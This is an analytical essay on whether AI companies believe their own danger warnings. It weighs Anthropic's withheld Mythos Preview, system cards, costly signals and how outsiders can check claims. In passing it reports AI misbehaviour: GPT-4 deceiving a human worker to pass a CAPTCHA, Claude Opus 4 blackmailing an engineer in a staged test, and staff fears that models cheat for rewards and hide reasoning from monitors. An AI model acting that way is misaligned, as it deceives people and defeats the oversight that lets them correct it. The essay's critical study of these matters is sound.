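Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Democrats were listening to growing populist discontent with AI. In August Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's share prospectus would list public hostility as a key risk. A firm that frightens the public gets most of the publicity, but new laws and protests against data centres also affect its competitors. A firm acting only in its own interest would therefore issue more alarming statements than is good for the industry.

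Axios also suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. The price investors paid in May shows little sign of such a discount.

### Who is attracted and who is put off

A danger label is most likely to attract people who need the dangerous ability. For example, a product that "finds and exploits software flaws" does work that a bank's security team already has to do. These buyers can also check the claim, as Mozilla did when its engineers fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, so they may try a product because of its label but will keep using it only if it works.

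A danger label may also appeal to people who buy partly for pleasure or to be seen with the product. The experiments are the best evidence for this, and Apple's G4 and the encryption T-shirt fit the pattern, since their buyers could enjoy the joke without serious risk. The effect on investors is less certain. They cannot test a withheld model, so they have to rely on signs such as labels, but Anthropic's valuation rose no faster than its sales.

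The label probably does little to attract a company that wants a program to answer customers' emails or sort invoices. Such a company needs a cheap and reliable product, and corporate complaints about Claude in the spring of 2026 concerned its price. A danger label may even put the company off by suggesting that the product needs close supervision or that a government might take it away. After the June order, Fortune reported that foreign customers might gradually move to models from their own countries, though Europe had no real alternative.

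The label can also drive away the people who seem to have the most use for a powerful model. A biology laboratory may sign up after reading that Claude is capable enough to be dangerous in its field, then find that the safeguards block its ordinary questions. A competitor could then win its business just by offering a model that answers them.

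## Do AI companies believe their own warnings?

Many people inside these companies plainly believe the warnings. It is less clear whether their executives believed each warning as worded, and commercial pressure has limited what the companies would give up.

### "Scare, hype, release"

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a "scare, hype, release" routine. In his account, Anthropic frightened newspaper columnists and held hushed meetings in Washington, and its valuation jumped. Then it "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay, just as customers were starting to limit their spending on AI. He added that some of Anthropic's founders had done the same with GPT-2 at OpenAI.

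Marcus's argument assumes only that companies do what is profitable, which is usually true. Sam Altman similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though his company was competing with it for the same customers.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) extends the charge to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and failures. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, although they look like compulsory safety labels. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how the model got a human worker to solve an "are you a robot?" puzzle by pretending to have poor eyesight, but left out the prompts and help the model had received from human testers. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others repeated the story, and Quanta Magazine suggests that such retelling is "the best advertising money can't buy".

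Marcus's account has weaknesses. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had safeguards, so the June release followed its announced plan. And between 2019 and 2026 the same people put many models on sale without withholding them first. Marcus could answer that a company can scare people without delaying a release, and point to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with an account of the model blackmailing an engineer in a staged test. But if every fault a company admits counts as advertising, no disclosure could be evidence of honesty.

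### The harms that get less attention

Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, telling the BBC that the warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". On this view, a company that talks about destroying humanity draws attention away from the environmental damage and exploited labour behind its products. The philosopher Shannon Vallor adds that such talk can make regulators feel outmatched. An official who thinks a technology is almost beyond human control may leave it to the people who built it.

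The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and presents them as frightening instead of exciting. A critic who says a social network can control its users' minds, for instance, is repeating what the network would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists rather than companies. In the Mythos case, the word fits commentators who treated Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious flaws as established before anyone outside the company had checked it.

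Bender's objection doesn't depend on what the companies believe, since a sincere warning can crowd out other subjects as well as an insincere one. It does assume that attention is limited, and there is some evidence against that. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments didn't measure how lawmakers spend their time.

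Vallor's fear came only partly true in 2026. The US government felt able to force Anthropic's best models off the market three days after their release. But in September the leading laboratories signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Officials had become more irritated than overawed. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

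### The case that they mean it

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in April that Anthropic's caution was costing it a lot of money. He thought Mythos Preview would probably have lifted the company's revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That estimate now looks too high, because Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third quarter and Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Safeguards and a shortage of computers may have held sales back, but Anthropic probably gave up much less than Wiblin thought.

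Some of Anthropic's admissions are better evidence of sincerity. It disclosed, for example, that it had accidentally let training affect the written reasoning that its staff read to check what a model is doing, a mistake outsiders would have struggled to discover. Quanta Magazine's explanation doesn't cover this admission, because botched training only makes the company look careless and doesn't make the product look powerful, as a story about a cunning model would.

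Amodei was also working on AI's risks before he had a dangerous product to advertise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates this work to 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he thinks AI in general is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that he carefully considered every sentence about Mythos Preview.

### How belief and interest can grow together

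Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He observes that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. He also writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Amodei's essay shows how this could happen without anybody lying. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible conduct attracts good staff and competitors then copy it. Anthropic has hired many people who chose it because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says customers and the media sometimes respond the same way.

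He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads, but it also means worrying about AI is good for Anthropic's business. People who fear AI apply to work there, while those who think the fear is silly go elsewhere. Those who join believe a careful company should be among the leaders, so they can regard each commercial success as a gain for safety. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since "being ahead also accelerates the field".

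A company could sincerely believe its warnings and still be biased by its commercial interests. It would make sacrifices that did little harm to its business and find good reasons to avoid the others. Because its staff would believe what they said, internal documents would not reveal the bias, and outsiders would have to look for it in which sacrifices the company made.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

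Cheap talk is a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. A company's claim that its model is dangerous is cheap talk if nothing happens to the company when the model is harmless. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of international politics, explains that people cannot credibly share private information if listeners can see a motive to mislead. A costly signal addresses this problem because it is an action that would be too costly for someone who did not mean what they said.

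A delayed release is evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the delay loses money overall. Suppose Halden, the invented maker of the lock-opening program, loses £2 million by delaying its sale for four months. If the publicity later brings in £3 million, Halden would profit from the delay even if it thought the program harmless, so the delay reveals nothing about whether it is worried. If the publicity brings in only £1 million, a Halden that thought the program harmless would sell at once to avoid losing £1 million overall. A Halden that would pay £5 million to avoid helping burglars would still wait, so a locksmith could infer from the delay that Halden is worried.

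Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which they wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four types of cost.

| Type of cost | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large testing facility |
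| Installment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing checks on a system after release |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Research into models whose workings people can interpret |

Imbrie and colleagues praised Anthropic for holding back Claude, the chatbot it had in 2022, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classed the delay as an installment cost and thought it showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed the release of ChatGPT.

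That reading is fair for the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the value of a popular chatbot was clear. It is less convincing for the months before, because Anthropic could hardly have known how much it was giving up. Holding back a model is also an installment cost, which a company can stop paying whenever it likes. Anthropic was selling some of the industry's leading models within a few years, so its restraint in 2022 is weak evidence of its motives in 2026.

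Imbrie and colleagues also treated the GPT-4 system card as a costly signal, since OpenAI spent time and money on it and risked its reputation by describing faults. Quanta Magazine treats the same document as advertising. Both readings are possible because nobody knows whether the card won OpenAI more admirers than it lost. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the underlying problem "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal implies. The paper also points out that a signal's meaning can change as companies learn to exploit it. This may have happened to system cards, now that readers expect an alarming anecdote in each one.

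Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and Altman complained to her that it criticised his company while praising Anthropic. He evidently thought such signals mattered to OpenAI's reputation.

### Applying the test to Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's conduct in 2026 makes sense whether or not the company believed its warnings.

| 2026 | If Anthropic thought the danger small | If Anthropic thought the danger serious |
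|---|---|---|
| February: dropped its promise to pause on its own | Likely, since the promise could have become expensive | Possible, if it feared that careless rivals would overtake it |
| April: withheld Mythos Preview | Possible, if the publicity was worth more than the lost sales or the model was not ready | Likely |
| June: sold a model of the same class with safeguards | Likely | Likely, if it trusted the safeguards |
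| October: warned investors that its safety views could provoke a backlash | Likely, since lawyers list every risk | Likely |
| November: asked for binding rules | Possible, if the rules would hurt rivals more | Likely |
| November: disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Unlikely, unless the delay had another cause | Likely |
| November: staff privately called unreleased models unsafe | Unlikely | Likely |

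Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is hard to interpret because nobody outside the company can calculate whether it lost more than it gained. Amodei emphasises the lead that Anthropic gave up, and Marcus emphasises the attention it gained. Both are right, and whether the decision shows that Anthropic believes its own warnings depends on which was larger.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Its retreat from that promise in February counts against its sincerity, but less than it first appears to. The promise did not bind the company tightly, because Anthropic could rewrite it and suffer only criticism. But a company interested only in looking careful would have had little reason to drop the promise, since it could have kept the wording and interpreted the conditions in its own favor. Anthropic openly gave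 up good advertising because it was unwilling to stop alone, which suggests that it took the promise seriously enough to worry about having to keep it.

The share prospectus is weak evidence either way, because adding one more risk to the lawyers' long list costs almost nothing.

### Fourteen days

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many firms with small custom models cannot.

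His objection applies to some of the plan. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them would cost it little and its rivals more. The objection does not apply to the waiting period, because Amodei would impose that only on advanced models "with significantly greater capabilities". A small firm adapting a model for its customers does not build such models.

The call for binding rules does not reveal Amodei's motive. A leading company that wanted to protect its position would ask for them, but so would a frightened one, because slowing down alone would lose it ground and might not make anyone safer. Sacks had seen this difficulty in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence and to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law "so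 you can form a cartel". He was in effect demanding that they show their concern through a sacrifice instead of a request for legislation.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that its CEO, Amodei, recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

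Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, takes the danger more seriously than Amodei and finds the offer pitiful. He assumes that a self-improving AI would escape human control after six generations, and calculates that six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should delay it whatever competitors do. Other people who fear AI disagree about whether a laboratory should stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against stopping, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have written replies in favour.

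The training delay was a bigger setback for Anthropic. The company postponed the start of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had caused the delay.

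Imbrie and colleagues would probably class this as a reducible cost. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems, which protect the company's most valuable property. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay either. Anthropic had floated on the stock market less than two weeks earlier at $83 a share, and on the morning of the essay the price rose about 8 per cent to $98.85, though one morning's rise can have many causes.

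### What staff say in private

Mills found that employees were more alarmed in private than their companies were in public, which suggests the warnings are not only a sales routine. Her sources at Anthropic and OpenAI described staff who wanted to keep the newest models inside the companies permanently, and some who wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. They worried that models learn to cheat to earn rewards in training and increasingly hide the reasoning that monitors rely on.

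This is the best evidence against Marcus. It was also poor advertising, because buyers learned from it that the best models might never go on sale. Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price the same week, though the report may not have been the cause.

Anonymous remarks to a journalist are not fully private, however, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to make them. Two dozen sources cannot show what most staff at two large companies think. Some employees have also spoken openly. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

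Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated". People who leave a company shortly before it goes public usually give up any shares they have not yet earned, so a resignation is normally a costlier sign of sincerity than an executive's essay. A secret arrangement to compensate Coxon would change that, but Sacks's suggestion is not evidence of one.

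### When everyone gives the same warning

Anthropic is no longer the only laboratory issuing such warnings. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and warned that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact the same day. Altman may have changed his mind since he complained of fear-based marketing, or he may always have believed in the danger and thought that Anthropic was exploiting it.

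A warning that every AI company issues can't make one company's model look stronger than another's. It could still attract investors to the whole industry, or help established firms get rules that keep newcomers out. The joint statements therefore weaken Marcus's explanation more than Sacks's.

The executives also gave up little by making these statements, because they asked to slow down together and kept working in the meantime. VandeHei and Allen ended their report on the November appeals with "Maybe we should believe them." That is reasonable if it means believing that the executives are afraid, but whether their fears are justified is a separate question.

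### Sincere people can be wrong

A costly signal can reveal what people believe, but their belief is only as good as their information and judgement. Employees who have used an unreleased model know what it did in tests, and outsiders should take their accounts of those tests seriously. But the employees have no special knowledge of how well banks, governments or rival laboratories would cope with the model. If two dozen employees all watched the same demonstrations and discussed them with each other, their accounts are not independent.

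People feared AI before anyone could make money from the fear. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes how a member of an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a future AI might torture people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said that the idea had given several members nightmares and breakdowns. Their fear was sincere, but that does not make such an AI any more likely.

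Institutions also make expensive mistakes in good faith. In 1976, American health officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic after a soldier died of swine flu. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The officials may have been right to take the precaution, but spending money on it did not make their forecast accurate.

Forecasts about AI are often hard to check. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that in September Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. If this hasn't happened by March 2027, that would not prove him wrong, because he gave six months only as the earliest possibility.

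Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But the British testers' results for Mythos Preview would be the same even if Amodei had designed every proposal to hurt competitors.

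## How can an outsider tell a credible warning from a promotional one?

An outsider can learn more by asking how likely the company would be to produce the same evidence for a harmless product than by asking whether its executives are sincere, since sincere executives can still be wrong about a danger. A warning alone is weak evidence, because a company that profits from warnings will issue many false ones. An independent test, an error rate or a dated prediction is much stronger evidence, and people who have never used the product can check some of these.

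### What a warning is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are real leaps in some dangerous ability, and their makers warn as freely as Halden did in the case where it found alarms good for business, issuing warnings for 90 per cent of the real leaps and 60 per cent of the other models. That makes 180 true warnings and 480 false ones, so a warning again raises the estimated chance of a real leap only from 20 per cent to about 27.

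An independent laboratory then tests all 660 models. Real leaps pass the test 80 per cent of the time, and other models pass 10 per cent of the time. So 144 real leaps and 48 other models pass, and a model that passes has a 75 per cent chance of being a real leap. A model that fails has about an 8 per cent chance.

The test accounts for most of that 75 per cent. A real leap is eight times as likely as another model to pass it, but only one and a half times as likely to come with a warning. The pass alone would have raised the estimate to 67 per cent. When companies are this fond of publicity, the absence of a warning is stronger evidence than a warning, since a model that comes without one has only a 6 per cent chance of being a real leap.

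Repeating a warning doesn't make it more credible, so if twenty newspapers report the same press release, the estimate should stay at 27 per cent. *5 Takes on Mythos*, a blog post by Fox that takes Anthropic's warning seriously, cites the concern of both the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. AISI had tested the model, so its concern is stronger evidence than Powell's, which shows only that an important person found the warning believable.

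Nobody knows the true percentages for AI companies, but the example shows that the number to ask about is how often a less impressive product would produce the same result. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview contained both weak and strong evidence. The model succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. That score is not evidence of a leap, because several older models also reach it. Completing the 32-step attack on a simulated company network was much better evidence, because no other model had done it.

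### What to look for

A credible warning names a specific threat. A vague warning can never be proved wrong, so a company can use it for any product. As Cheng and colleagues explain, Anthropic's researchers said they were most worried that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete one. Another laboratory can test whether the model does this. By contrast, Apple's advertisement attributed to the Pentagon a fear of computers falling into "the wrong hands", which nobody can test.

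A warning is also more credible if the company decided in advance what would count as dangerous. Otherwise it can look at the results and set the threshold just below them. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI recalls that in June 2025, as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology, it described the extra safeguards it was preparing. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, on the blog of the security company Socket, that GPT-6 Astra later became OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" threshold for hacking. But a company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them, as OpenAI did when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. A threshold set in advance can also be out of date, as the 2,000 MTOPS limit was when it caught the G4.

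A warning should compare the new model with what attackers already have, because marginal risk depends on that difference. The best comparisons put old and new models through the same test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, reports that success on its "easy" hacking challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on "hard" ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the difficulty labels are probably less reliable than the gap between the models.

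The comparison should also include the AI tools that criminals already use. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one skilled person who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, directing every stage of the attack. It also reports Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on ordinary ones. The danger a new model adds is therefore the harm criminals could do with it beyond what they could already do with last year's AI.

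Error rates matter because a count of successes leaves out the failures. In May, Anthropic wrote that the internet company Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, and that Cloudflare's team considered its false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gave neither rate. But for the open-source flaws, it published both the false positive rate, 9.4 per cent, and the number of findings checked, so readers could judge how far to trust the rate.

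Success rates are just as easy to misread. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts some simulated attacks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, whereas AISI averages over single attempts. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 20 per cent by AISI's method but have a 97 per cent chance of a pass by OpenAI's. Both methods are reasonable, since an attacker with enough time can keep trying, but their results are not directly comparable.

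Independent access matters because a company can choose to publish only the tests its product does well on. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one reader's reaction that nobody outside could evaluate the model or tell what part people had played in finding the flaws. Early access alone doesn't make a tester independent or its results easy to check. The security firm XBOW had access to Mythos Preview and called it a "significant step up" on XBOW's private benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm any further details of the benchmark with the firm.

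A warning should give a date by which others can check it. By convention, security researchers already publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes first. Anthropic follows this convention, and according to an article summarised by daily.dev (2026), a news site for programmers, the company was expected to give a full public accounting by July. Anthropic published a good deal in May, including a ledger of individual findings, but then left the ledger unchanged until shortly before Garrity audited it in September. In July, outsiders could count the totals but had no new findings to check.

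Finally, the restriction should match the danger. A company that wants to look exclusive can limit anything, so a warning is more credible when the company limits the specific ability it says it fears. Anthropic gave its hacking model to people who defend software and now offers three tiers of access based on the work a security team does (Anthropic, 2026), which fits its stated fear. The encryption rules of the 1990s were a poor match for the danger they were meant to address, since officials allowed the export of code printed in a book but refused a licence for the same code on a disk.

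### Four labels on the day they appeared

The table applies these tests to what an outsider could have known when each label became news. PGP's label became news in the autumn of 1993, when newspapers began reporting on the criminal investigation.

| | Power Mac G4, August 1999 | PGP, autumn 1993 | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat? | No, only "the wrong hands" | Partly: spies and criminals could hide their messages | Partly: several kinds of fake text, with no estimate of scale | Yes: finding flaws and building exploits |
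| Threshold fixed in advance? | Yes, but out of date | Partly: only 40-bit keys got quick approval | No | None in the announcement |
| Comparison with existing tools? | No | No, though the algorithm was already in print | Only with other language models | Partly: with Anthropic's previous model |
| Error rates? | Not relevant, since a formula gave the rating | Not relevant | Partly: about half the samples were reasonable | Partly: 198 reports checked, no overall false alarm rate |
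| Independent access? | Yes, anyone could buy one in the United States | Yes, the source code was public | Only to a small version | Partners only, then AISI's results a week later |
| Date for checking? | Only the date on which the limit would rise | None | None for the feared misuse | Public accounting expected by July |
| Restriction matches danger? | Poorly, since buyers could link slower PCs | Poorly, since criminals at home could use it | Partly: it stopped amateurs but not governments | Mostly: defenders first, no general sale |

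Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The G4 does fairly well on openness, which let anyone who looked up the figures work out in an afternoon that the label exaggerated the danger.

The same goes for PGP, whose critics could point to published mathematics and to the program itself. GPT-2 is harder to judge, because on 14 February 2019 outsiders had only hand-picked samples, a small version of the model and the company's statement that it was unsure. The right verdict was that nobody knew yet, but few newspapers said so. On 7 April, the Mythos Preview claim was specific, plausible and mostly unchecked. A week later, AISI's results strongly supported it.

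### What emerged later

Outsiders learned almost nothing new about the G4 after Apple launched it, because the White House had already given up on controlling computers that fast. Nearly all the evidence about GPT-2 came after OpenAI had applied the label, from the company's reader surveys and monitoring.

The later evidence about Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. In May AISI tested a newer version, which took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the model appeared to have gained new abilities. But Project Glasswing members had received the newer version on 7 April, so the improvement did not come from a month of further development. The rise could also be luck, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large,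 in that direction, nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on the industrial simulation, where the earlier one had failed, is better evidence that it was stronger.

Outsiders can also check public records of how attackers behaved. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found signs that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) notes that this roughly matches the rate for all flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) concluded that "the threat level has not changed".

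That eases one fear, that defenders who report thousands of flaws would give attackers thousands of easy targets. But it barely tests Anthropic's warning, which was about hostile people having a model like Mythos. The figures cover the first half of 2026, when the model was on general sale for only three days, so they would look much the same whether or not it was dangerous. The count also includes only flaws whose finders mentioned using AI, which criminals do not report. Recorded Future (2026), which sells information about cyber threats, likewise found that most AI-enabled attacks in those months added to existing methods and were not fully autonomous.

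Anthropic's forecast that rivals would soon have similar models has held up. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Anthropic deserves some credit because it made the prediction in public, within a stated period, and could have been wrong. The result doesn't show how dangerous Mythos Preview was in April.

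### One evaluation, several stories

AISI's April evaluation is a useful case for journalists because every outlet had the same short document to work from. The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the network, so it could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended one.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the word does not appear in AISI's post. The article mentioned "controlled conditions" but not the absence of defenders, the fact readers most need to interpret the result. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* erred in the other direction, opening with the claim that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, which AISI had not tested. The article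 quoted AISI's actual words further down, so only readers who stopped early would have been misinformed.

Two other reports drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same figures. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, on the Scottish technology site DIGIT, described the model as strong on isolated tasks and weaker on long chains of attack. An article that techbargains6 (2026) reposted from Ars Technica found it ordinary on isolated tasks but unusually good at chaining them together. Quinn compared the model's 3 successes in 10 with a perfect score, while Ars Technica compared them with every other model's score of zero. The comparison with other models is the right one for judging whether the model was a leap, but neither comparison is suitable for advising a company with good defences.

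Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* led with advice to install updates and control access. Its headline was the least exciting of the group and probably the most useful to someone who runs an office network. The Decoder gave the scores and caveats together and reported the critics' comparison with GPT-2.

The same thing happened in December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) had the more dramatic headline, although its accompanying summary mentioned that the safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) began with "Yes, in a test setting". Its first paragraph alone gave readers enough to understand the result: the successes (12 out of 12), the quickest run (5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing), and the conditions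 (safeguards off, no security team watching, and a setup error that gave the model a head start).

Caveats can fit in one sentence, such as "In 3 of 10 attempts, the model took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending." That sentence would have prevented most of the errors above.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had described many of these mistakes years earlier. For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they analysed more than 50 articles from five publications. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) presents the results as a list for editors. Four of the pitfalls apply directly to danger labels: reporters treat a company's staff as neutral experts, reuse the wording of its publicity, print performance figures without explaining how they were measured, and leave the limitations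 until the end.

One of their examples is a 2019 CNN article that said AI might match medical specialists at diagnosing disease. Fewer than 1 per cent of the papers in the underlying study had followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted near the end of the article said this was the study's real message.

Sceptical writers make these mistakes as well. The CSIS article argues that fears of autonomous AI attacks are misplaced, but it also states without attribution that Mythos Preview exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. That was Anthropic's claim, and outsiders could check little of it at the time. An article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane as saying that reporters who pick up whatever a model's producer says "end up becoming a PR machine themselves". The article is about *How To Report Better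 on Artificial Intelligence*, a Pulitzer Center guide that Kapoor wrote with two journalists.

The eighteen pitfalls predate ChatGPT and were meant to catch exaggerated praise, so a journalist needs to adjust them when assessing a warning. The list discourages comparisons with human skill, for example, on the grounds that AI tools work only in narrow settings. But AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours for the simulated attack is one of the most informative figures in its post, as long as the reporter describes the setting. Nearly all the pitfalls also lead to overstatement, so a journalist could avoid every one and still understate the danger by writing, wrongly, that tests had shown the model could not attack a well-defended network.

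### Checks that don't need the model

Researchers without access to a withheld model can still check a good deal, starting with the public catalogue of known software flaws, whose entries are called CVEs. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious entries from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. A publicity stunt alone could not have produced that increase, but the June count, like the one for May, reflects spending as well as ability.

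Attribution is harder. In April, Garrity found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited its researchers and only one named Glasswing, according to daily.dev's summary. By the summer, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs. Outsiders could therefore verify little of the claim at the time. The other findings may still be real, because a flaw normally has to be checked, reported and fixed before it gets an entry.

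Anyone with a spreadsheet can also check whether a company's figures agree with one another. Garrity found 82 CVEs in Anthropic's main ledger but only 70 in the separate ledger meant for CVEs. For another kind of security notice, the main ledger had 77 entries and the separate one had 49. He suspected that the ledger was partly AI-generated, with too little human review. Such mismatches suggest careless records but don't prove inflated claims, especially as the separate ledgers had too few entries. They are still a good reason to ask for corrections.

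Researchers can also re-analyse published test scores if they know the highest score a model could get. The ExploitGym benchmark, for example, tests whether models can turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. Its designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow the required kind of attack, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65 per cent, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33 per cent, which could look weak to someone who didn't know it was about half of the estimated maximum.

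An outsider can easily check a company's documents for omissions, but should search everything the company has published before calling something missing. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, complained that the 244-page document on Mythos Preview gave only seven pages to the central claim. Those pages had no baseline for comparison and never mentioned fuzzers, the standard tools that find flaws by feeding a program random input. The complaint was reasonable about that document, but Anthropic's separate technical account, published the same day, did compare the model with an older one.

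A more demanding check is to test whether publicly available models can do the same things, as AISLE tried to do with small ones. A fair test gives each model a whole program to search, including the code without flaws. If a researcher finds the flaws cheaply this way, that is good evidence that the withheld model adds little. Failure is weaker evidence of the opposite, because a more skilled researcher might have got more out of the same models.

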